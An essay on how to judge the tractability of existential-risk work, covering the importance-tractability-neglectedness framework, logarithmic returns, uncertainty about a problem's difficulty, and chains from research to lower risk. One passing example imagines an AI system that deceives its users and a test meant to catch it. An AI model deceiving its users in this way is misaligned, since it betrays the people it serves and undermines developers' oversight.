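# Tractability in existential risk work: why importance and neglect are not enough without a credible plan

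## The three factors and the claim about plans

In March 1986 Richard Hamming, a mathematician who had spent thirty years at Bell Labs, gave a talk on why so few scientists make significant contributions. In the transcript, *You and Your Research* (2008), he names three outstanding problems in physics: time travel, teleportation and antigravity. Solving any of them would have brought a Nobel Prize and as much money as one wanted. Nobody at Bell Labs worked on them in his time, and Hamming did not find this odd, saying "They are not important problems because we do not have an attack."

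Hamming used "important" in two senses. At first he meant the size of the payoff, and by that measure antigravity is as important as anything in physics. Then he said that a problem is important if there is "a reasonable attack" on it, meaning a way to begin that might lead somewhere. He spent most of the talk urging scientists to be more ambitious, though this second sense could easily become an excuse for unambitious work. He described joining the chemists' table at lunch, asking them what the important problems in their field were, and then asking why they were not working on them. He also said that the best scientists know ten or twenty important problems for which they are still looking for an attack, and that they drop everything else when a relevant idea turns up.

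The distinction between Hamming's two senses also applies to work on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Two commonly cited sources of such risk are advanced artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and limit outbreaks of disease, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Success in either field could bring enormous benefits, but that does not mean a given project has any prospect of bringing success closer.

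### Where the three factors came from

The usual vocabulary for this question comes from philanthropy. In 2012 the staff of GiveWell Labs, an offshoot of the American charity evaluator GiveWell, were trying to decide which fields a donor should enter. Open Philanthropy's *Strategic cause selection*, a post from that period, reports that at most large foundations the founder seemed to choose a field "from the heart" and the staff then planned carefully within it. The GiveWell Labs team guessed that the choice of field, which philanthropists think about least, accounts for most of the variation in how much good they do.

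The post lists some qualities of a good cause: a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be, a shortage of people able to close the gap through markets or politics, few other strong funders, and good results from the funders already there. It does not list tractability, the prospect of making progress, as a separate quality. GiveWell (2013) still described its aim as finding causes with high potential for impact and little existing philanthropy, although GiveWell staff by then also gave weight to an issue's tractability and room for more funding.

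Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, set out the three criteria together in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* in May 2014. He was choosing among political causes, so he defined the criteria in terms of policy victories: how much good a victory would do, how likely one was, and how much of the existing advocacy pushed for the same thing. GiveWell Labs became Open Philanthropy that year and took its present name, Coefficient Giving, in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

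Later in 2014 the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt turned the three criteria into ratios, and 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with a large social impact, built its own rankings on his version. What a donor or job-seeker wants to know is how much good one more pound or one more person would do. That is hard to guess directly. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks it into parts that are easier to estimate one at a time:

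- Importance is how much good would come from solving a problem, or a given share of it.
- Tractability is the share of the problem that one would expect a given proportional increase in resources to solve. 80,000 Hours uses a doubling.
- Neglectedness is how much one added unit of resources raises the total already devoted to the problem, in proportion. An extra £100 is a large addition to a tiny budget and a negligible one to a huge budget.

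(80,000 Hours calls the first two "scale" and "solvability".) The entry on the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, from the wiki of a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, gives the ratios in a form that makes the arithmetic plain:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra pound}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% rise in resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% rise in resources}}{\text{extra pound}}$$

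Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The result is the good done per extra pound.

Suppose a town's potholes cause 200 punctured tyres a year, and its council spends £10,000 a year on repairs. Solving 1% of the problem would prevent 2 punctures. If raising the budget by 10% would solve 5% of the problem, then each 1% added to the budget solves half a percent. An extra £100 is 1% of the budget, so it would solve half a percent of the problem and prevent one puncture.

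If the council already spent £100,000, with everything else unchanged, the same £100 would raise spending by only 0.1% and prevent a tenth of a puncture. If the town's winters were so hard that every repair known to the council crumbled by spring, the middle ratio would be zero, and so would the product, however many tyres burst and however little the council spent. And if the repair crews' heavy lorries broke up more road than the crews mended, the middle ratio would be negative, and extra spending would cause more punctures.

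### How far two factors can carry a problem

Lead poisoning is important, neglected and tractable. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* puts the toll at over 1.5 million deaths a year, against only $10–15 million a year in philanthropic funding before the organisation launched a dedicated fund in 2024. People also knew specific ways to reduce lead poisoning and could measure whether they worked. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, the authorities acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

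80,000 Hours uses ageing as the contrasting case. Almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, and only a tiny number of research institutes try to prevent its causes. One reason for the neglect, though, is that many scientists believe the problem to be very hard. So neglect is an ambiguous sign. It can mean that others have overlooked an opportunity, or that they looked and found no way in. (80,000 Hours does not write ageing off, since its size and neglect might still make up for the difficulty.)

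On the 80,000 Hours scoring system, importance and neglectedness can make up for very low solvability. Each factor is scored so that two points stand for a factor of ten, which means the scores are added instead of the ratios being multiplied. Eliminating the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics gets 16 points for importance, and curing cancer gets 12. Suppose the world spends $1 million a year on a problem worth 16 points, which gives it 10 points for neglectedness. Suppose also that it has the lowest solvability score in the table, 0, meaning that doubling the effort would solve one ten-thousandth of the problem. Its total is 26. Cancer research receives over $80 billion a year by Coefficient Giving's count, so cancer gets roughly 0 for neglectedness. Even if doubling that money were certain to cure cancer, which would earn 8 points for solvability, the total would be 20, which is six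 points, or a factor of a thousand, below the nearly unsolvable problem.

Nobody proposes that ranking, but it is not absurd, since a very small chance of preventing a very large disaster can be worth funding. But the comparison depends on that one ten-thousandth being real. The table has no row for zero, because zero has no logarithm, and no row for work that makes the problem worse. Someone who doesn't know whether a project helps, and so enters the lowest score, has therefore assumed that it helps a little. This hardly matters for a problem of ordinary size, but for an existential risk the importance score turns that assumption into a strong recommendation.

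### The claim in three parts

The sceptical argument about work on existential risk is really three claims:

- (a) Some work on a grave and neglected risk does not lower it.
- (b) Some of it raises the risk. The usual word for this is backfire.
- (c) Before anyone has solved the problem, it is hard to tell which work is which.

People tend to conflate these claims, but they need different evidence. Because the first two are only about "some" projects, one useless project and one harmful project would be enough to establish them. A funder also needs to know how common such projects are and how large their effects are. Suppose ten projects cost the same. Two of them each cut a risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, seven do nothing, and one raises it. If the harmful project adds a hundredth of a point, paying for all ten still lowers the risk. If it adds three hundredths, paying for all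 ten raises it. A funder who could tell the projects apart would pay for only the two good ones, so (c) matters most in practice.

80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives evidence that all three claims hold for ordinary social programmes. It cites David Anderson of the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, who estimates that perhaps 75% or more of rigorously evaluated programmes have small or no effects. A few do harm. Scared Straight, which showed young American offenders life in jail, probably led them to commit more crimes than similar children who never went. When 80,000 Hours asked hundreds of people to guess which programmes worked, their guesses were hardly better than chance.

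We can't simply apply these figures to existential risk. Anderson's estimate covers programmes that somebody chose to evaluate, and they aim to change human behaviour, not to secure a laboratory or an AI system. More importantly, a government can run a social programme in some places and not in others, compare the results, and stop if they are bad, which nobody can do with extinction. Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, recognised the difficulty when he named global catastrophic risks as a priority for GiveWell Labs. He had found that of 82 foundations, two worked on nuclear non-proliferation, one on biological threats, and none on any other such threat apart from climate change, which made the area look badly neglected. But he warned that it would be extremely difficult to judge whether a project there had succeeded, even by indirect signs, because the projects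 address low-probability events.

Hamming's physicists are an imperfect model for existential risk work in two ways. An antigravity enthusiast may waste a career but does not make gravity any stronger, whereas work on existential risk can backfire, so the case for caution is stronger than it was at Bell Labs. The second difference favours action, because a physicist with no attack on antigravity this decade loses little by working on something else until one appears, but an engineered pandemic could happen in the meantime.

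Hamming's standard for an attack on a problem was a reasonable place to start. A credible plan is a stricter standard, because it requires a stated chain of steps from an activity to a lower risk, with a reason to think each step will work. A researcher who has a promising first experiment but no idea how its result would make anyone safer may meet Hamming's standard, but not the stricter one. A good part of the disagreement about existential risk work is over which standard should apply.

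The argument is compatible with the risks being large. If anything, it is stronger when they are, because a backfire then does more harm. A funder can accept all three claims and still think that a particular project is likely to help, or that the useful projects outweigh the harmful ones, as in the first version of the ten-project example. 80,000 Hours holds that a problem can be worth tackling if it is extremely big and neglected, even if it seems hard to solve.

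The philanthropists who drew up the three criteria have also grown less confident about tractability. In 2014 Karnofsky was already hesitant to dismiss any issue as fully intractable, because it is hard to predict when a political deadlock will break. Coefficient Giving now gives tractability somewhat less weight than in its early years, and importance significantly more, arguing that a field that looks hopeless in year two may become tractable by year five. It cites its early support for the American movement to allow more house-building, which has since won major reforms in New York and California. This is a fair reason not to treat a pessimistic first assessment as final. The example is weaker evidence about existential risk, because housing campaigners can tell they have won when the law changes, while people working on existential risk may have no such clear sign of success.

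## How tractability is estimated, and where the estimate fails

Tractability is the hardest of the three factors to quantify. A funder can count the money already going to a problem and guess, very roughly, what a solution would be worth. But the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve depends on how hard the problem is, and for an unsolved problem that is usually unknown. Cotton-Barratt's 2014 post *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives examples such as building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture (an old question about prime numbers) and writing down a concrete description of human values. Nobody can estimate what these would cost even to within a factor of ten, whereas someone could produce a fairly good estimate for giving every child a laptop, which is also hard.

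Cotton-Barratt showed that this degree of ignorance is enough to derive an estimate. The best argument for ranking problems mainly by importance and neglectedness depends on this short derivation.

### An unknown threshold

Suppose a problem has a fixed difficulty D, measured in resources. The work achieves nothing until the total resources used reach D, at which point it succeeds completely. Proving a theorem is roughly like this, since a proof with a gap doesn't establish the theorem. Real work involves luck, and some people's efforts are worth more than others', but Cotton-Barratt believes that allowing for this would not change the results much.

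Nobody knows D, so the next step is to say how likely each value is. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Someone who can't guess even the order of magnitude of D has no reason to think it likelier to lie between £1 million and £10 million than between £1 billion and £10 billion. Cotton-Barratt therefore spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, from the lowest plausible difficulty, D<sub>min</sub>, to the highest, D<sub>max</sub>. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches R is then the fraction of that range, counted in orders of magnitude, that the spending has covered:

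$$P(\text{success by } R) = \frac{\ln(R/D_{\min})}{\ln(D_{\max}/D_{\min})}$$

A doubling adds the difference between the chance at 2R and the chance at R:

$$\frac{\ln(2R/D_{\min}) - \ln(R/D_{\min})}{\ln(D_{\max}/D_{\min})} = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(D_{\max}/D_{\min})}$$

R cancels out, so each doubling of spending adds the same chance of success regardless of how much has already been spent, as long as spending stays within the range. This pattern is called logarithmic returns.

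Suppose a problem might cost anywhere from £1 million to £10 trillion to solve, and each doubling of spending in that range is equally likely to be the one that solves it. The upper figure is ten million times the lower, or about 23 doublings, so each doubling has about a 4.3% chance (ln 2 / ln 10,000,000 = 0.693 / 16.1). Going from £1 million to £2 million adds the same chance of success as going from £1 billion to £2 billion, which costs a thousand times as much, so an extra pound does much more for a neglected problem.

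In a later post in the series, Cotton-Barratt included the benefit of a solution. He derived the value of an extra pound as kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is the total spent so far and k is a constant. He had not set out to reproduce the three factors, but B corresponds to importance, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability.

He then applied a version of the formula to nuclear fusion. He guessed that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is an even chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. On those guesses, an extra dollar returns about $22. If the even chance comes only at 10,000 times the spending so far, the return is about $11. This hundredfold mistake about the difficulty only halves the estimate, because the formula uses the logarithm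 of the difficulty.

Other mistakes matter more. If a problem is probably impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, the chance of eventual success is close to zero and so is k. k is also close to zero if a solution is certainly far beyond present means, as with sending people to other stars. Cotton-Barratt writes that either of these can "kill the tractability".

### What past failure does to the estimate

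In this model, failure oddly raises the chance that the next doubling of spending succeeds. Suppose the world has spent £1 billion on the problem above without solving it. That rules out the three lowest orders of magnitude and leaves four, so the chance rises from 4.3% to 7.5%. This happens because the model assumes that £10 trillion would be enough.

A reader of the post, which the Global Priorities Project published, asked how long one should expect to practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it works. Cotton-Barratt agreed that he had assumed the task to be possible, and suggested multiplying the result by the probability that it is. That is sensible, but it does not remove the oddity. Suppose there is an even chance that our problem is impossible. After £1 billion without success, the chance that it is impossible rises from 50% to about 64%, as one would expect. Yet the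 chance that the next doubling solves it also rises, from 2.2% to 2.7%. (That doubling now costs another £1 billion, of course.)

A record of failure is a reason to stop only when there is further evidence, for example that researchers have tried every method they know. Even the modest conclusion that D must exceed the amount spent so far assumes that people would have recognised success, a condition Cotton-Barratt states in passing. People would recognise success with fusion, but they might not recognise a method that made a very capable AI system safe.

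### From one problem to a whole field

For a single problem, the smooth curve describes a forecaster's uncertainty, even though the problem itself is solved all at once or not at all. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) also claims that in fields containing many different problems, actual returns tend to be logarithmic.

His companion post on the theory explains why. He assumes that a field's problems range over several orders of magnitude in difficulty, and that the hard ones are on average no more valuable than the easy ones. Researchers solve the easy ones first. About as many problems cost around £10 million as around £1 million, so solving the more expensive batch brings about the same benefit at ten times the cost. He found a similar pattern when researchers picked the best problems first or worked on everything in parallel, though returns fell off a little more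 slowly in the parallel case.

Some evidence supports the pattern. Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. American drug approvals have followed a similar course, although it is unclear how much of that is because researchers have used up the easy discoveries. Both fields have succeeded many times, so their records provide little evidence about a field that has not yet succeeded.

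Some estimates use curves other than the logarithm. Cotton-Barratt mentions a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic relationship between the total number of contributors to a field and the number of first-rate ones in mature fields. In new fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total, so doubling the total meant about 41% more first-rate contributors. If this is a fair proxy for progress, which Cotton-Barratt doubts, extra effort in a young field may achieve more than the standard model predicts. According to the forum post *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Coefficient Giving treated returns to its own grants as logarithmic by default but used a curve with more slowly diminishing returns for GiveWell's. On that curve, doubling the spending lowers the value of the next pound by about 23%, compared with 50%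 under logarithmic returns.

Cotton-Barratt's theory excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than the next best, and this condition matters more for existential risk than the exact curve. Alignment research might be such a field, if it has one central problem and other results are of little use until someone solves it. For such fields, he recommends going back to the model of a single unknown threshold.

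### The hundredfold range

The strongest case for relying on importance and neglectedness comes from Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. In debates about priorities, people often respond to the claim that problem A is 300 times larger than problem B by saying that A might also be 100 times less tractable. Kwa argues that this response is a very strong claim, even though it sounds modest.

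Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. For a problem ten times less tractable, a doubling would give only a 1% chance, and it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach a 10% chance. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are more tractable than this. He estimates that with 1,000 times the present effort, humanity would have much better than a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be almost certain to be solved by a single doubling, and few important and neglected problems are that tractable. Most problems worth discussing therefore fall within a hundredfold range, from ten times less tractable than the baseline to ten times more.

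The threshold model helps explain why the range is so narrow. If our uncertainty about a problem's difficulty is spread over ten doublings of resources, or about three orders of magnitude, each doubling has a 10% chance of solving it. A 1% chance would require uncertainty spanning a hundred doublings, or about thirty orders of magnitude, and few people are ever that uncertain about the cost of something they think is possible.

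The range also casts doubt on the bottom of the 80,000 Hours table, where doubling resources solves one ten-thousandth of the problem. Under logarithmic returns, solving 10% of such a problem would take a thousand doublings, which multiplies resources by a number with 302 digits. The score must therefore describe a problem that is probably insoluble, or one where returns aren't logarithmic, rather than one that is merely very hard.

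Importance and neglectedness vary much more than this. Kwa points out that malaria kills about 1,000 times as many people as the nerve disease ALS. He also compares the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century, 0.1%, with the roughly 30% that many alignment researchers give for advanced AI. Both figures are personal judgements, and people who choose to work on alignment are more likely than most to think the risk is high. If the figures are even roughly right, AI is about 300 times as important a problem. When two problems are equally neglected, a 300-fold difference in importance outweighs even the largest difference in tractability that the range allows. Under Kwa's assumptions, then, a funder who knows a problem's importance and neglectedness usually knows enough to rank it.

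### Whether existential risks are exceptions

Kwa gives three cases where the argument fails. The laws of nature may rule out a solution, as they may rule out teleportation. Returns may be far from logarithmic. Or there may be no plan of attack, a case for which he quotes Hamming's remark about antigravity. Even if teleportation is possible, he says, a physicist could do little to achieve it except study some area of physics that might one day lead to a theory permitting it, and this indirect route is unlikely to work.

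Nobody has shown that preventing engineered pandemics or aligning AI systems is impossible, so the case for treating existential risks as exceptions has to rest on the other two grounds.

Some biosecurity work clearly departs from logarithmic returns. A comment on Kwa's post describes the model as a prior held in ignorance, a starting estimate for someone who knows nothing about a problem's structure, and gives the COVID-19 vaccine as a case where people knew better. At the start of the pandemic, nobody had spent anything on developing and distributing one. Raising the total from $1 million to $2 million would have left no appreciable chance of success, because neither sum could deliver doses to billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had a good chance. Stockpiling masks has roughly constant returns, because the second million masks cost about as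 much as the first and protect about as many people. The hundredfold range is of little use in either case, but the funder doesn't need it because the task and its price are known.

Alignment is closer to the conditions the model was made for, but people disagree about whether a plan of attack exists. One reply to Kwa quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on alignment for longer than almost anyone, as saying that the institute did not see "a promising angle of attack on the core problem". Many other researchers think they have one. But if Bensinger was right, alignment falls under Kwa's exception, and the hundredfold range does not apply to it.

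Another commenter tried to use past effort as evidence about tractability. They estimated how long a student would need to solve various mathematical problems, including study time: about 10 hours for a huge multiplication by hand, 100 for an olympiad question, 20,000 for a really tough research question, and 100,000 or more for one far ahead of its time. They then estimated that technical alignment had already received about 100,000 hours of work (20 researchers at 20 hours a week for five years) without any consensus on a solution. The figure is a guess, and the field is far larger now. On the threshold model, those hours would only rule out the easiest versions of the problem, as the £1 billion did above.

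The thread then turned to a student who has spent 100 hours on a problem without solving it. One side thought the chance of success in the next 100 hours was probably still above 1%, since the student might hit on a trick. The other thought it could easily be lower, because the student would already have tried every tool they had. The two sides came close to agreeing that the chance depends on whether the student can learn new material. A student without books or teachers may be stuck for good, but one with a library would have to exhaust every promising paper before giving up. One participant thought an academic subfield working on alignment was more like the student with the library. I find this persuasive about a field's chances over decades, but less so about any particular project, which may be using tools that have already failed.

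Because the range excludes problems with no plan of attack, a funder can't cite it to show that work on an existential risk must be reasonably tractable. The sceptic disputes whether anybody has such a plan. Once somebody does, the argument is strong, because the sceptic can't just say that the problem is hard and has to explain why it is so much harder than the Riemann hypothesis.

### Neglect as a warning

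Neglect can be a sign of difficulty, as with ageing, and another comment on Kwa's post argues that the logarithmic model therefore fails for problems that almost nobody works on. The commenter had studied adaptation to extreme heat as a possible area for donors, but ruled it out because they could find no organisation working on it to fund. They also imagined a brilliant scheme to reduce air pollution in China that nobody could pay for because of the rules on foreign funding. A donor could start an organisation, but the first money would go on setting it up and would make no direct progress on the problem.

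Suppose that doubling the resources spent on a neglected problem would solve 10% of it if others had simply overlooked it, but none of it if they had examined it and given up. If half of all neglected problems were abandoned in this way, the average is 5%, and if nine in ten were, it is 1%. Allowing for abandoned problems therefore lowers the estimate by a factor of two, or perhaps ten, while one problem can easily be a thousand times more neglected than another. Neglect is still a good sign on balance unless competent people have tried and dropped almost every neglected problem.

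Existential risks are also neglected for a reason unrelated to difficulty. Most of the people who would benefit from preventing extinction live in other countries or haven't been born yet, so they can't pay for the work or vote for it. This explains why governments and companies would spend too little on the general problem, but not why specialists who already care about it have left a particular approach alone. When they have, it is worth asking them why.

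### How the definition of a problem changes its score

Tractability measures the share of a problem that work solves, so it depends on where the problem begins and ends. A commenter on Kwa's post imagines a researcher who will solve alignment after twenty years of work. We could describe today's work as part of solving alignment, or as part of solving a small sub-problem the researcher will finish tomorrow. The work and the money spent are the same either way, but alignment is vastly more important than the sub-problem, so today's work must solve a vastly smaller share of it. The tractability of the same work can therefore differ by far more than a hundredfold depending on which problem we say it addresses.

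Another commenter suspects that tractability seems to vary so little partly because people define problems in similar ways. We tend to define them so that they are mostly unsolved, but not so large that we obviously couldn't make progress. For example, fewer than 10% of the world's people are undernourished, yet hardly anyone describes global undernourishment as 90% solved.

This flexibility does no harm as long as a funder uses the same definition for all three factors. But it is easy to switch definitions by mistake, for example by confusing a problem with one approach to it. Suppose that 40% of the risk from advanced AI comes from developers who want to build safe systems and don't know how, and 60% from developers who would not use a safe method if they had one. Finding such a method can remove at most 40% of the risk, however much anyone spends on it. If doubling resources would solve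 10% of the research problem, it would solve only 4% of the larger one. This correction is small because the research addresses a large share of the risk. If it could address only 1%, the same doubling would solve 0.1% of the larger problem, a tenth of the lowest value in Kwa's range, even though the research problem itself has ordinary tractability.

A funder can make a similar mistake with neglectedness. Suppose it measures the importance of biosecurity by the harm from all pandemics, but counts as existing resources only the £100 million labelled as work on catastrophic pandemics. If vaccine research, disease surveillance and hospital infection control also reduce the danger, and add the equivalent of £9.9 billion, the field looks a hundred times more neglected than it is. The same error is possible with AI, where engineers who make ordinary products more reliable may be doing relevant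 work without calling it safety. Funders can also overlook future spending. A problem that few people work on today may attract a great deal of money before the danger arrives, in which case it is less neglected than its current budget suggests.

The most misleading slip is to widen the cause. Consider a programme of safety inspections at high-containment laboratories. A funder estimates its importance from the accidents that could happen over the next ten years. Someone then proposes to redefine the cause as preventing laboratory accidents over the next ten thousand years. Three things happen to the score:

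- Importance rises 1,000-fold, because the period is 1,000 times as long.
- Neglectedness hardly changes, because almost nobody is spending money on the laboratories of the distant future.
- Tractability should fall 1,000-fold, because the inspections still affect only the first ten years. But a funder who has learned that tractability rarely varies by more than a factor of 100 will mark it down by 100 at most.

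The score therefore comes out ten times higher, even though the same inspectors visit the same laboratories. This can happen without anyone cheating, because people who work on existential risks naturally describe success in the widest possible terms, and much of what they describe may not be achievable now.

The remedy is to define the problem as the part that the spending could affect, and to lower the estimate of its importance to match. A funder can also skip the three factors and ask what the next £1 million would pay for and what that would achieve. One legitimate reason to keep a wide definition is that some work helps with many sub-problems at once and would look unimpressive if judged on any one of them. A funder who uses a wide definition for this reason should be able to say what that work is.

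### Deadlines and outcomes that may already be settled

Most research problems get solved eventually, so extra work usually brings the solution forward. Existential risks are different because a solution that comes after the catastrophe is no use. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (Fin Moorhouse, 2024) adapts the threshold model to such problems. The relevant quantities are the chance that total effort passes the problem's difficulty, D, in time, and how much one more contribution adds to that chance.

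Suppose the world will spend £1 billion on a problem before the deadline, and a group of donors could add £100 million. Their best guess is that solving the problem will take £1.05 billion. If they treat this guess as certain, they will conclude that their money turns failure into success. If they accept that the figure could be anywhere between £1 million and £10 trillion, their money raises the chance of success by about 0.6 percentage points. Moorhouse doubts that anyone treats a guess as certain so openly, but he worries that people working on AI overestimate the chance that their own work will be decisive. He recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that you will probably not make the difference, while thinking that the small chance justifies the work.

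In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that a single guess can also make work look worse than it is. If the donors had guessed £10 billion, they would have concluded that their money was useless, even though on the wider view it still adds the same 0.6 points. Moorhouse's argument therefore applies to undue pessimism as much as to overconfidence.

Moorhouse also explains why it can be wrong to multiply separate averages of the factors. Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two puzzles to put in a box. One pays $1,000 but has less than a 0.1% chance of being solved in an hour, and the other pays $1 and is almost certain to be solved. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about half, which suggests that an hour's work is worth about $250. (Moorhouse's post gives both sums as ten times larger, apparently a slip.) The hour is worth less than $1,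 because the puzzle with the large prize is so unlikely to be solved. Existential risks could easily have this structure. If AI systems are easy to align, developers will probably manage it without extra research, and there is little risk to remove. If they are extremely hard to align, the risk is enormous but extra research may barely reduce it. Multiplying the average risk by the average tractability would then overstate the value of the research.

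Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), which grew out of a note by Cotton-Barratt, gives a formula for a closely related worry. Someone lobbying for a bill in a city council might face one of two situations. In the first, the councillors are undecided. In the second, the mayor has already decided and most councillors will follow, but the lobbyist doesn't know which way. The lobbyist would put the chance of the bill passing at 50% in both cases, but lobbying seems much more worthwhile in the first.

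To express this, the essay works with the odds of an outcome, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. It assumes that a unit of effort always shifts the logarithm of the odds by the same amount, α. If p is the chance of the outcome without the extra effort, the gain in probability is αp(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and shrinks towards nothing as p approaches 0 or 1. Someone who is unsure about p has to average over its possible values, and the average works out as

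$$\alpha\left[\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) - \operatorname{Var}(p)\right]$$

where p̄ is the average value of p and Var(p) is its variance, a measure of how spread out the possible values are. For a given average, more spread always means a smaller expected gain.

If p is known to be 50%, the bracketed term, p(1 − p), is 0.25. If p is instead equally likely to be 1% or 99%, its average is still 50%, but the bracketed term falls to about 0.01, and the same lobbying achieves about a twenty-fifth as much. A less extreme case is a standard distribution that expresses great uncertainty and is densest near 0% and 100%. The term then averages 0.125, half its original value.

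Forethought applied the formula to flourishing, which means achieving a mostly great future if civilisation survives. Under its best-guess distribution, allowing for uncertainty cut the expected effect of work on flourishing by about 60%. The cut was smaller for work on survival, where extreme values of p are less plausible because nuclear near-misses suggest that survival was never guaranteed, and it isn't hard to imagine humanity surviving. After the adjustment, survival looked about twice as promising relative to flourishing as it had before. These results depend on distributions that Forethought chose by judgement, and it considers even a twofold change small given how great the uncertainty is.

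This result supports the sceptic less than it first appears to. The possibility that humanity is already doomed or already safe does reduce the value of trying to change the outcome, but only by a factor of about two on Forethought's distributions, which leaves most of the case for working on a very large risk intact. The model is much less useful for estimating α, the effect of a unit of effort. Forethought notes that α varies enormously between problems, and its proof that the expected gain can never fall below zero assumes that α is not negative. To estimate α for a particular project, or even to tell whether it is positive, someone has to examine what the project would do.

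## The steps from a piece of work to a lower risk

Most work on existential risk lowers the risk only if other people do something with it. A researcher may invent a test that catches an AI system deceiving its users, but the company that built the system has to run the test, and then hold the system back if it fails. A credible plan gives a reason to expect each of these steps. For most projects, five things have to be true:

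1. The work yields a usable result.
2. The people who control the danger use it.
3. Once in use, it removes some share of the risk.
4. It would not have happened anyway.
5. The gain lasts.

Any risk that the work adds then has to be subtracted from the benefit.

A plan can fail because the people who have to use a result reject it, even if every other step is sound. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* gives the example of the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis, who realised in 1847 that patients would live if doctors cleaned their hands. Infections on his unit plummeted. But he quarrelled with his colleagues, who came to regard him as a crank, and the hospital demoted him and gave up handwashing. Thousands of patients died over the following decades, until other researchers proved him right.

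### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. The total risk from some technology is 10%, and a research project might reduce it. The project has a 20% chance of yielding a usable result. If it does, there is a 30% chance that the companies building the technology use it. In use, the result would remove 5% of the risk, which is half a percentage point. There is a 50% chance that nobody else would have produced it in time. Leaving aside whether the gain lasts, the expected cut in the risk is

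$$10 \times 0.20 \times 0.30 \times 0.05 \times 0.50 = 0.015 \text{ percentage points}$$

That is about one chance in 6,700 of preventing the catastrophe, which would be a very good return on an ordinary research budget. But suppose the project also has a 1% chance of adding 2 points to the risk, perhaps by helping a careless company build the technology sooner. This adds 0.02 points in expectation, so on balance the project raises the risk by 0.005 points.

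Of a hundred such projects, on average three cut the risk by half a point each, one adds two points, and the other 96 change nothing. Three times as many projects help as do harm, but funding all hundred would still raise the risk by half a point on average.

Whether the project does good or harm depends on its chance of backfiring, which nobody could estimate precisely. The break-even point is 0.75%, so the project does good at 0.5% and harm at 1%.

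Errors in the other figures multiply, so someone whose figure for each of the four links is twice too high overstates the benefit by a factor of 16. The links also depend on one another. AI developers will readily use a result that makes their products more reliable, but they would probably have paid for that research themselves, so a high figure for the second link is often a reason to lower the fourth. But a long chain can also make a project look worse than it is. If regulators could use the result as well as companies, an estimate of the second link that counts only companies is too low.

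### Two attempts to put numbers on the chain

Few people publish estimates of how much they expect existential risk work to achieve. One donor, who edits AI safety research, published some in round numbers while deciding whether to give to that field or to malaria nets. The donor assumed that AI has at least a 6% chance of destroying the world, and that some interventions would reliably remove at least a tenth of that risk. The donor also assumed at least a 10% chance of identifying those interventions and, once they are identified, at least a 10% chance of carrying them out. Multiplying these figures by the roughly 8 billion people who would die gives 480,000 lives saved in expectation, equivalent to cutting the risk by 0.006 percentage points.

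The donor also assumed that the next best way to save lives is to buy malaria nets, at about $4,000 a life, and that we want to save as many lives as possible. Work on AI risk is then the better choice as long as the whole effort costs less than $1.92 billion.

The donor did not believe this conclusion and thought the last two 10% figures were far too high. Engineering ideas rarely work the first time. Attempts to slow a technology down against strong economic pressure have seldom if ever succeeded, and any solution would have to be acceptable to the major governments and technology companies. If both figures should be 1%, the chain saves 4,800 lives in expectation, and nets save more lives per dollar unless the effort costs less than $19.2 million.

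A reader replied that these doubts rested on too high a standard. Preventing the worst accidents may require only that AI systems avoid flagrantly unintended behaviour, which humans often manage to do. Developers may get several chances if progress is gradual, and a smaller group of actors could agree on a narrower goal. The reader also noticed that some of the doubts appeared under both premises, so they might be counted twice. The donor largely accepted these criticisms.

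I think a more basic weakness of the chain is that it doesn't include a specific project. It assumes that good interventions exist and assigns a probability to finding them, so a donor can't use it to decide what to fund. It also leaves out what other people would do anyway and the chance that the work makes things worse.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users enter a range of values for each uncertain quantity, and the program draws from those ranges many times to show how widely the results vary. For existential risk projects, users can also set the chances that a project has no effect or backfires. One set of values gives a project a 97.3% chance of no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that it helps and a 30% chance that it does harm,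 and the harm is 30% as large as the benefit would have been.

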